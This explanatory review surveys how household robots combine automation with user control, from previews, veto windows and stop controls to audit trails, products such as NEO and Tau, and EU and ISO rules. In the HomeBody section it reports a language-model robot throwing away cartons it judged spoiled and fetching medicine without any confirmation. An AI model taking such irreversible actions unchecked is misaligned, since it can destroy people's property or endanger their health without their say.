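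How often the robot asks may also matter. A meal takes dozens of bites, so asking before each one is much more of a nuisance than asking a few times a day before closing a drawer. Someone who has sat down to eat has already agreed to the food, so the robot only has to get the timing right. Explicit commands can interrupt a conversation too. Participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study preferred speaking to the robot when they ate alone, but rated a web interface higher when they ate with others.

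People can welcome a robot's suggestions and still want it to ask before acting. In Hu, Sato and colleagues' *NarraGuide* (2025), 20 people toured a geology museum remotely through a robot that talked about the exhibits and suggested where to go next. On average they accepted 2.9 suggestions and rejected 0.9. Many appreciated the guidance because they didn't know the museum, but some felt that the robot took away their autonomy when it moved on without asking. One hadn't finished looking at an exhibit and wanted the robot to ask "Would you like to move on" instead of announcing the next stop.

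Seven of the 20 participants described a clear sense of control, eight had mixed feelings and five felt little control. The voice commands caused some of the trouble. Participants couldn't interrupt the robot while it was talking, and one struggled to get it to make a slight turn. Asking permission would not have fixed either problem. Users can still feel powerless when a robot asks at every exhibit if they can't stop it between questions.

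These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm them. The 15 people who compared feeding methods were 22 years old on average and used a real robot, while the four people in the furniture study were in their 70s and 80s and watched videos. Age, experience or fear of falling could explain the difference just as well as the tasks. Even if all four had asked for confirmation every time, the share of older people who want it could still be only about 40%.

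None of these studies compared an uncertainty gate with preview-and-confirm, and none followed people who lived with a robot for months. They also can't show how much control people would want over a robot they knew was almost always right. Researchers could test this by letting people use a highly reliable robot for several weeks, then offering to turn off its questions one type at a time. If users turned off questions about which bowl to use but kept questions about what to cook, fear of mistakes probably wouldn't be the reason.

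## Ways to combine high automation with user control

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels put automation and human control on a single scale, so more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they are two separate dimensions and that a good design can provide high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, adopts this view and lists two ways to fail: over-automation, which leaves people too little control, and over-control, which leaves too little of the work to machines.

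Shneiderman gives the example of a pump that delivers pain medication after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A pump that sets the dose from body sensors is more automated, but the patient can't control it and the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger and the overdose protection but uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose.

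Shneiderman doesn't recommend combining high automation with high user control for every task. An airbag has to inflate without asking, and a household robot should likewise brake on its own when a child runs in front of it. Someone playing the piano wants to make the music themselves.

### Some decisions have only one maker

Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, describes the common objection that autonomy is zero-sum, though he thinks the full picture is more complex. According to the objection, every decision a person hands to a robot, such as which bowl to pick, leaves the person with one fewer to make.

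This objection also applies to the pain pump. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient decides when to ask for a dose and the machine sets its size. Giving the patient more say over the size would leave less to the machine. The pump can score high on both dimensions only because the task contains several decisions. Shneiderman is therefore right about whole tasks, but the single scale still applies to each decision within them. He also acknowledges that the field lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, so the case for two dimensions rests on examples.

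A user can let a robot make a decision and still control it at another time. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) gives the example of a thermostat, which runs the heating minute by minute while residents set the temperature for the day. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, but people on Earth choose their destinations. With a kitchen robot, the user can set a rule before it picks a bowl, stop its arm while it is reaching, or have it put the bowl back.

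Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, argues that delegating a task doesn't in itself give up autonomy. If Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to buy groceries and choose what he likes, she remains autonomous as long as her choice is voluntary and informed. Prunkl also cites Floridi and Cowls, who say people should be free to choose which decisions to delegate and to reverse that choice. But taking back a task doesn't reverse what has already happened, such as John spending this week's grocery money.

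### Control before the action

A user can program the robot in advance. People in Yang and colleagues' survey felt more agency over a robot they had taught than over one its manufacturer had programmed, but the survey didn't require them to do the teaching. In *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 21 people programmed a simulated household robot with a tool called Tabula. The user speaks a command and draws a path on a map. If they say "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draw a line from the garage to the kitchen, the software adds the step of picking up the groceries first and chooses a cabinet to put them in.

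Having the software fill in missing steps saves work, but it means the user writes only part of the program. Eleven participants liked this help and 13 felt that the software's assumptions took away control, including four who said both. Some of the 13 doubted that the robot had enough information to choose the objects and actions. Others wanted more control over its route, including which areas it should avoid. Participants relied on the list of finished steps to find mistakes, and four wanted to edit a recording instead of deleting it and starting again. Users may therefore need a preview even of programs they have written.

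A *standing permission* takes less effort because the user approves a whole class of actions once, for example "put away any dishes on the kitchen counter". The robot then compares the object, the place and perhaps the person making the request with its list of permissions. If all match, it acts without asking. A limit forbids actions, for example "never open the desk drawer" or "never hand a knife to a child", and should override any permission.

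A permission can cover more than the user had in mind. Someone who lets the robot put away dishes may be thinking of dirty plates, not the saucer that holds their hearing aid. A permission can also outlast the reason for it, as when a guest moves in and leaves things on the counter. People may grant permission just to stop the questions, as some Claude Code users probably did when they clicked "don't ask again". In each case, a narrow permission that expires after a month would do less damage.

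Limits depend on what the robot can detect. To obey a limit on metal bowls, it has to recognise metal, so if it mistakes steel for plastic, both the limit and the plan fail. A limit tied to a place is easier to enforce because it needs only a map and the robot's position. Shneiderman describes similar guards in existing machines, which don't have to work out what the person wants. A self-cleaning oven locks its door above 600°F (about 315°C), and a jet's reverse thrusters engage only when a landing-gear sensor detects that the plane is on the ground.

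### Control during the action

**Blending.** In Collier and colleagues' joystick study, software mixed the user's movement with its own. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, call this *policy blending* and write it as

(1 − α)U + αP

where U is the user's input, P is the movement the robot's policy recommends, and α is again the robot's share of control. Its value can change from moment to moment. Dragan and Srinivasa made it depend on the robot's confidence, which rose as the arm approached the object the robot had selected. In a "timid" version, α increased with confidence but stopped below 1, so the user never lost control. In an "aggressive" version, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum.

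Eight students used both the aggressive and the timid version to reach for the farther of two objects. When the robot had selected the correct object and the grasp was difficult, all eight did better with the aggressive version and preferred it. When the robot had selected the nearer, wrong object, the timid version was faster and users clearly preferred it. On easy tasks with the correct object, opinions were split, and some people chose the timid version because they felt more in control. Averaged over all the tasks, the aggressive version took 19 seconds longer, but the researchers had made the robot select the wrong object in half of them, so the aggressive version would compare better if the robot were usually right.

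This α has the same weakness as an uncertainty gate. If the user's hand passes close to the wrong bottle, the robot becomes more confident that the user wants that bottle and pulls harder toward it, when it should give the user more control. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) calls computing α the hard part of blending, because the right value also depends on the task and on the user's skill, intention and preferences.

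Blending can even turn two safe movements into a collision. Suppose the user steers 30 cm to the left of a glass and the robot plans to pass 30 cm to the right. If α is the robot's share of the blend, the blended path passes the glass at −30 + 60α centimetres, with negative numbers meaning left. If the arm needs 15 cm of clearance, it hits the glass at any α between 0.25 and 0.75.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) derives this problem mathematically. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) confirms it in automatically generated test cases, where collisions occurred even when the human input was nearly optimal. Such collisions can also be very hard to predict, according to *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016). A designer can reduce the risk by checking for obstacles on the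 blended path as well as on the two original paths.

Combining two sources of control is still difficult when a second automatic controller replaces the user. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) explains that a controller built for performance and one built for safety can cancel each other out when blended. To prove that the combination is safe, the designer may have to let the safety controller intervene earlier than necessary.

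**Switching.** The user and the robot can also take turns, with one of them in full control at a time. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, built a system in which either the operator or the software can switch between manual steering and autonomous driving. The software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an idealised planner recommends. It smooths the shortfall over time so that a brief pause doesn't count:

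new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old average

If the average shortfall exceeds about 0.07 metres per second and the robot isn't reversing, the software hands control to whichever side doesn't have it. The researchers chose these numbers to match when operators in an earlier experiment had switched on their own. The shortfall can be at most 0.1 metres per second, so if a robot that has been driving perfectly suddenly stops, the software takes about 20 readings to switch.

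In a simulated disaster area, this system improved driving and performance on a second task, and reduced the operator's workload, compared with one in which only the operator could switch control. On a real robot, the researchers observed a "conflict for control" between operator and software. The rule makes such conflicts likely because the idealised planner uses a map without obstacles, so an operator who slows down for rubble or stops to look at something appears to be doing badly. The method also assumes that whichever of the two takes over can do better, which is false if the room is too dark for the robot's camera and the operator relies on the same picture.

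**Veto windows.** A robot can announce an action, such as "I'm taking the plates to the sink," and give the user a limited time to veto it. Formosa calls this user *on the loop*, because they may decide but don't have to. With preview-and-confirm, the user is *in the loop*, because the robot needs their approval before it acts.

If the user says nothing, a robot with a veto window acts, while one that uses preview-and-confirm waits. Suppose a user would object to 4% of the robot's announcements but misses a quarter of all announcements because the tap is running. With a veto window, the robot then does something unwanted about once in every 100 announcements. A veto window therefore suits actions that are easy to reverse, and the robot shouldn't use one when nobody is in the room. The window need not cause a delay, since the robot can make the announcement while it drives to the table and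 touch nothing until it arrives.

**Stopping.** A stop control halts the robot at once when the user presses a button or says a word. The rules may require one anyway, but the user has to know about it and be able to reach it. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The airliner had an automatic system that the manual didn't mention and that pilots hadn't learned to override, and two crashes killed 346 people.

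Stopping immediately isn't always safest. A robot that freezes while pouring boiling water will keep pouring, and one that cuts power to its arm may drop a pan. The designer therefore has to define a safe stop for each kind of action, such as tilting the kettle upright before the arm stops moving. Stopping also can't undo what the robot has already done. If it has poured half the kettle into the wrong cup, the user can save only the other half.

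### Control after the action

If the robot moves a mug from the desk to the kitchen, it can undo the action by carrying the mug back, because the action has an opposite, the robot has recorded where the mug was, and moving the mug hasn't changed it. If the robot throws away a letter, the user can retrieve it until someone empties coffee grounds onto it or takes out the rubbish. After that the robot can't restore the letter, so whether this action is reversible depends on how soon the user notices.

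A designer can extend the time in which a mistake can be undone. Instead of putting paper in the bin, the robot could put it in a box and empty the box a week later, much as a computer moves deleted files to a trash folder. This makes a mistake less harmful, so by the threshold rule the robot can act with less confidence. But even a mistake that can be undone can inconvenience the user, who may have to search the house for a mug the robot moved before they can have coffee.

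Users can undo only what they know about. Shneiderman recommends reports that confirm when a task is complete, and audit trails, records that let people trace errors later. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2022) also highlights audit trails in its *Book Review* of Shneiderman's later book. A useful report from a household robot would give each object's old and new position, with a photograph. If the robot mistook a hospital letter for a leaflet, the text "recycled one advertising leaflet" alone wouldn't alert the user to the mistake.

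Corrections can also teach the robot, but one correction can mean many things. If the robot takes a mug to the kitchen and the user puts it back on the desk, the user may want the robot never to touch that mug, or only to wait until they have finished their coffee. A user who leaves the mug in the kitchen may approve of the move or may not have noticed it. The robot could avoid repeating the action that day and ask about a general rule only after several similar corrections.

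### When no instruction comes first

These later controls matter more when a robot acts on its own initiative, because the user hasn't asked for anything. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, distinguish three levels. A *reactive* robot knows the user's goal and how they will pursue it. At the next level, the robot knows the goal, such as setting the table, but has to predict what the user will do. In *unprompted assistance*, it has to work out the goal as well. They argue that only this last level frees people from the effort of delegating.

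One way to measure the worth of a highly automated robot is to compare the user's day with the robot to the same day without it. The robot helps if the user achieves more or spends less effort, and it does harm if the user has to undo or redo things.

Earlier tests replayed a fixed record of a person's day and checked whether the robot's choices matched it. In such a test, a misplaced bowl counts as one error and has no later effect. In a real home the bowl stays there, so the user changes their plans and the robot faces a situation it hasn't seen. Patel and Chernova therefore simulated three households in which the robot's actions had lasting effects. A language model played the user and could accept each move, undo it or take the object somewhere else.

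Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, did far worse in this test. SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.63 to 0.22, and STREAK's fell from 0.68 to 0.002. The F1 score combines the share of the robot's moves that were useful with the share of the possible help it gave.

In Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, a language model sorts the user's past actions into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast. For each goal, the software learns the usual order and timing of the steps. It then infers the current goal from what the user is doing, predicts the next goal, and moves objects when its confidence passes a threshold. It also learns how early to act and which placements the user tends to accept, and it doesn't immediately repeat a move the user has rejected.

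The table shows results with the language model as the user, as percentages of the actions the user would have taken alone:

| Method | Net actions saved | Actions disturbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Perfect knowledge of the user's next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% |

"Net actions saved" subtracts the extra actions the user took to undo the robot's work. A disturbed action is one the user still had to do, but with the object in an unexpected place. For every 100 actions, GAP saved about 18 and disturbed about 12, so it helped overall only if each disturbance was less trouble than about one and a half ordinary actions. A user who spent five minutes looking for a cereal bowl would have been better off without the robot that morning.

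The results also depended heavily on how the simulated user behaved. With a scripted user who followed the usual routine and fetched misplaced objects, the language model alone saved 19.5% of actions and GAP saved 30.8%. Real people might respond differently from both simulated users, and Patel and Chernova call for studies with human participants.

Rejected moves were useful training data. When the researchers trained only on accepted moves, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbances rose by 19.1 points with the scripted user. Discarding rejected moves may make the training data less like the home the robot works in.

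GAP works like an uncertainty gate, except that the robot does nothing when it is unsure instead of asking. When the language model acted as the user, only 62% of the robot's moves towards the current goal and 53% of its moves to prepare for a later one were useful. That accuracy may be tolerable in a robot that only moves things around, but most households would not accept it in one that throws things away.

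### A layered policy

These mechanisms can work together because each catches errors that others miss. In the policy below, the robot applies the layers from top to bottom. "Personal" actions are those that involve someone's body, health, money or private papers, or a choice the user has asked to make themselves.

| Layer | Rule | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | Don't take any step that breaks a limit | Familiar from ovens and aircraft, but the studies described here don't test it in household robots |
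| Question | Ask if the instruction has several readings and the difference matters | Ren and colleagues tested questions on real robots |
| Preview | Show irreversible or personal actions and wait for a yes, whatever the confidence | Studies have tested how well people judge previews, but not this rule for choosing when to show them |
| Action | Otherwise act, with a veto window if the action might disturb someone | Uncertainty gates have been through many tests, but veto windows in the home have not |
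| Monitoring | Pause if the movement is likely to fail, and always obey a stop | Lyu and colleagues tested pauses on a real arm |
| Afterwards | Report, offer to undo, and learn from corrections | Patel and Chernova tested learning with simulated users |

The policy's order and combination of steps are a synthesis, and none of these studies tested it as a whole. Its weakest point is probably how the robot decides what counts as irreversible. A robot that judged this from the object could mistake a letter for scrap paper and throw it away without a preview. It would be safer to judge from the action and always treat throwing away, pouring, cutting and heating as irreversible. A language-model planner specifies the action, so the robot can apply this rule even when it has misidentified the object. Moving an object would count as reversible unless it is fragile or the user has listed it as an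 exception.

A user asks a robot to fetch a mug, and there are four clean ones in the cupboard. The user probably doesn't care which one they get, so the robot brings the nearest without asking. If the user wanted the blue one, they say so and lose perhaps 20 seconds. If the gripper is about to miss the handle, the monitor pauses the arm and the robot tries another grasp.

Suppose a user asks a robot to clear a table that holds some plates, a half-full glass, a letter and an unfinished jigsaw. The robot has standing permission to clear plates, so it starts with those. While carrying them, it asks its only question, which is whether to leave the letter and the jigsaw where they are. Emptying the glass to wash it would be irreversible, so the robot puts it on the counter with the drink still in it. The user can pick it up again, and the robot doesn't need to ask about it.

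Suppose a user tells a robot to throw out the spoiled food, and it finds ten items and is 98% sure that each one is spoiled. If its errors are independent, there is still an 18% chance that at least one is good. The robot shows photographs of all ten in one preview, and the user removes the blue cheese from the list. If nobody answers, the robot leaves the food in the fridge, because silence can't count as approval for an irreversible action.

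**"Bring me my prescribed medicine."** The robot shows the label, the name on it and the time of the last dose, then waits for a yes, because returning the bottle wouldn't undo a swallowed tablet. The user may have forgotten taking a tablet an hour ago, so a limit they agreed with a pharmacist, like the limit on a pain pump, can stop the robot from bringing another dose too soon. An asthma inhaler needs a different arrangement, since someone struggling to breathe may not be able to confirm anything. The user can give standing permission while they are well, and the robot then brings the inhaler at once and leaves it to them whether to use it.

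## What robots in use and the rules require of users

The layered policy would have a robot wait for approval before it throws food away or brings medicine. Makers of the first home robots say the owner decides when the robot works, which rooms it may enter and when a stranger may take control, but doesn't approve each action.

### What NEO's owner approves

NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X, "works autonomously by default", according to its product page, 1X's *NEO*. The owner requests a chore, such as "Get the door", by speaking to the robot or by giving it a list of chores and a time. For a chore it doesn't know, such as "Laundry", the owner can schedule a session with a 1X Expert, an employee who guides the robot remotely.

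The owner's approval covers a whole session of remote control. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that owners can set the hours when operators may take over and mark rooms that the robot may not enter under remote control. These settings limit when and where an operator may steer the robot, but they don't cover individual actions, such as putting a wool jumper in a hot wash.

What customers will get is less clear than what 1X has shown. In October 2025, Fortune reported that NEO had done none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggested that NEO probably couldn't do any task longer than 30 seconds alone. According to The Robot Report, 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights. In 2026, OODA Loop reported that 1X still hadn't specified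 which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

1X (2026) announced a system in which the user gives a spoken or typed prompt, a video model generates a video of what it predicts the robot will do, and a second model turns the video into movements. In the company's demonstrations, its NEO robot packed a lunch box, ironed a shirt and brushed a person's hair. The video could serve as a preview, but 1X describes the robot as going straight from the video to the movement. Showing the user the video first might help with a task as personal as hair brushing, though a predicted video can look right when the movement would fail.

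heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit buys a place on a waitlist, and the information on the company's website is a general illustration, not a warranty. "Autonomous by default" is therefore better evidence of what 1X intends than of what an owner will see.

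Koetsier also describes a video of a defective NEO head that controls a television. Someone asks it to pick a film, and it starts *The Lord of the Rings* without asking anything further. That is sensible because a viewer who dislikes the choice can change it in seconds, but it would be a bad way to handle laundry, where a mistake can be harder to undo.

### A cleaner with someone else at the controls

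Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco for $30 an hour. In September, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported that the robots had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums in about a month. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes the service as an invitation-only pilot.

Min writes that the robots are not autonomous and that a trained operator controls each one remotely. CBS News describes more automation, with technicians who supervise the AI through VR goggles and step in when a robot gets stuck. The accounts may differ mostly in emphasis, since Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that mostly humans direct it. In both accounts, someone other than the customer makes many of the decisions.

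Suppose the robot is clearing clutter and finds a pile of papers next to the recycling. The operator can recognize the papers even when faulty vision software might not, but doesn't know whether the customer still needs them. The customer may also be unable to object through the robot. Under Tau's privacy policy, as Min reports it, cameras record the whole session but the microphones are disabled. This protects private conversations, but a customer who calls out "not those" needs another way to reach the operator.

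The technician also has a stop control, which puts the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor, according to CBS News. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Tau could then give their decisions about the papers to the customer or to the robot.

### When the wrong person answers

An uncertainty gate makes the robot ask a person for help when its uncertainty is high, and in most of the experiments that person knew the right answer. A remote operator often doesn't know it. The operator's reply lets the robot continue, but the user has had no part in the decision.

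Waymo's robotaxis get help from a remote assistant rather than the passenger. According to Axios, the car's driving system determines when it needs help and sends a specific request. The assistant, who may be thousands of miles away, replies with guidance but doesn't drive the car. The request might be about how to get through a construction zone. Leaving the passenger out works here because they have already chosen the destination and probably know no more about the roadworks than the assistant does.

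At home, an operator can also free a stuck gripper, probably better than the owner could. But an operator may be worse than the robot at judging what the owner wants. Say the robot is 70% sure which of two piles of papers the owner wants to throw out, and an operator who has never met the owner would choose correctly 60% of the time. Calling the operator takes none of the owner's time, but following the operator's answer raises the robot's chance of a mistake from 30% to 40%. Asking an owner who answers correctly 97% of the time would lower that chance to 3%.

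A better gate would send each question to the person who can answer it, so the operator would get questions about a stuck gripper and the owner would get questions about the papers. It would also tell the owner how often an operator had stepped in. Otherwise, an owner who never hears a question could think the robot is very capable even if it receives help at every step. Yang and colleagues' survey suggested that people may also feel less in control when a third party steers the robot.

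### HomeBody and the bad cartons

A general-purpose model can now make many of these decisions without an operator. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, connects OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model uses camera images to choose from a library of skills, including walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. There is no vision-language-action (VLA) model between GPT Astra and the skills, and the researchers did no training specific to the kitchen.

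The robot first explores the room from viewpoints the model chooses. The model then uses the recordings to build a digital copy of the kitchen in a simulator. It can use saved images to find things that are no longer in view, and feedback from each skill to change its next decision when something fails.

In one demonstration, the instruction was to put all the coffee bags "in the middle" and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons "that have gone bad". In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine, asked the robot to get it, and added that it should throw out "the bad carton" too. The researchers' accounts of the two tasks include no clarifying question and no confirmation step. The model settled these points by itself:

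| What the instruction left open | What the robot did | If it had been wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where "the middle" is | Gathered the bags on the kitchen island | Someone moves the bags |
| Which cartons have gone bad | Threw away the ones it had selected | Good food is in the bin |
| Where the medicine is, and which medicine | Found it in a drawer and handed it over | The person may notice from the label, or may take the wrong medicine |
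| What to do first | Delivered the medicine, then threw out the carton | Probably a short delay |

The cartons are the clearest case for a preview. Cartons of spoiled and fresh milk look the same from outside, so the model's choice is a guess unless it can read a date or has some other clue. The medicine is more dangerous, but the person can check the label at the handover before swallowing anything, whereas they can check a carton only if they are watching.

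Two demonstrations in one kitchen can't establish how often the model would choose the wrong carton, but they show that a confirmation step would be easy to add. Because the model calls separate skills, ordinary software could hold back any command to put an object in the bin until the user approves a photograph of it. A four-second wait for approval would be a small part of the task, because the robot is slow. The researchers play parts of their video of it picking an object from a drawer at 14 times normal speed.

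### Which rules cover a home robot

Tau's cleanings take place in the United States, and 1X plans its first deliveries there, so European Union law doesn't govern them. It would apply if the companies sold the same robots in the EU. International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though manufacturers often use them to show that a product is safe.

| Rule | Robots it covers | When it applies |
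| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Those with AI that the Act classes as high-risk | For AI in products, August 2027 under the 2024 text |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU, with an exclusion for many household appliances | 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servant robots | Published in 2014, voluntary |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance, including many humanoids | Drafting was under way in 2025 |

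In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products until as late as August 2028. Legislators also discussed leaving AI in machinery mainly to the machinery rules, which would limit where Article 14 applies directly. Whether or not the delay is adopted, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of a home robot sold in late 2026.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may never cover a robot's decision about which carton to throw away. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. For machinery, this requirement applies to certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A network that stops the robot's arm when a child comes near could therefore be high-risk, while the language model that chooses the carton might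 not be if separate software keeps people safe.

### Oversight without a yes

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let people oversee them effectively while in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

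The same article requires confirmation before action only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. The legislators therefore considered approval before action but did not require it for robots in general.

Under Article 14, the people assigned to oversee a robot need not be the people who live with it. A remote technician with a good view and a working stop control could fill the role, so a maker might satisfy the article without asking the resident which papers to keep.

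The Machinery Regulation comes closer to requiring a preview. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour that works at varying levels of autonomy must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including what it is going to do and why. The machine doesn't have to wait for an answer. A robot that announces "I'm taking this carton to the bin because the date has passed" and keeps walking could meet the requirement. If the user has time to object, the announcement also gives them a chance to veto the action.

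The regulation also requires such a machine to stay within its defined task and movement space, and to let people correct it at all times to keep it safe. Most machinery needs an emergency stop. Starting a machine generally takes a deliberate human action, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if that creates no hazard, so a person can start a whole list of chores with one button press.

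A home robot may be exempt from all of these requirements, because the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. Whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance is debatable. The exclusion is less likely to cover a robot built for a commercial cleaning company than one sold to a family.

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers of personal care robots to keep the risk of harm from the robots' wrong decisions acceptably low, either by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the effects of a wrong one. A confirmation step could be one way to do this, but the standard doesn't require one for every action.

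Even stopping a humanoid is difficult, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that these machines are heavy and may thrash about as they try to get up. The ISO 25785-1 project covers robots that have to keep their balance, but at industrial sites rather than in homes. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, which is also the main concern of the machinery rules and the ISO standards. A robot could comply with these rules and standards and still cause other kinds of harm, such as recycling the only copy of someone's will.
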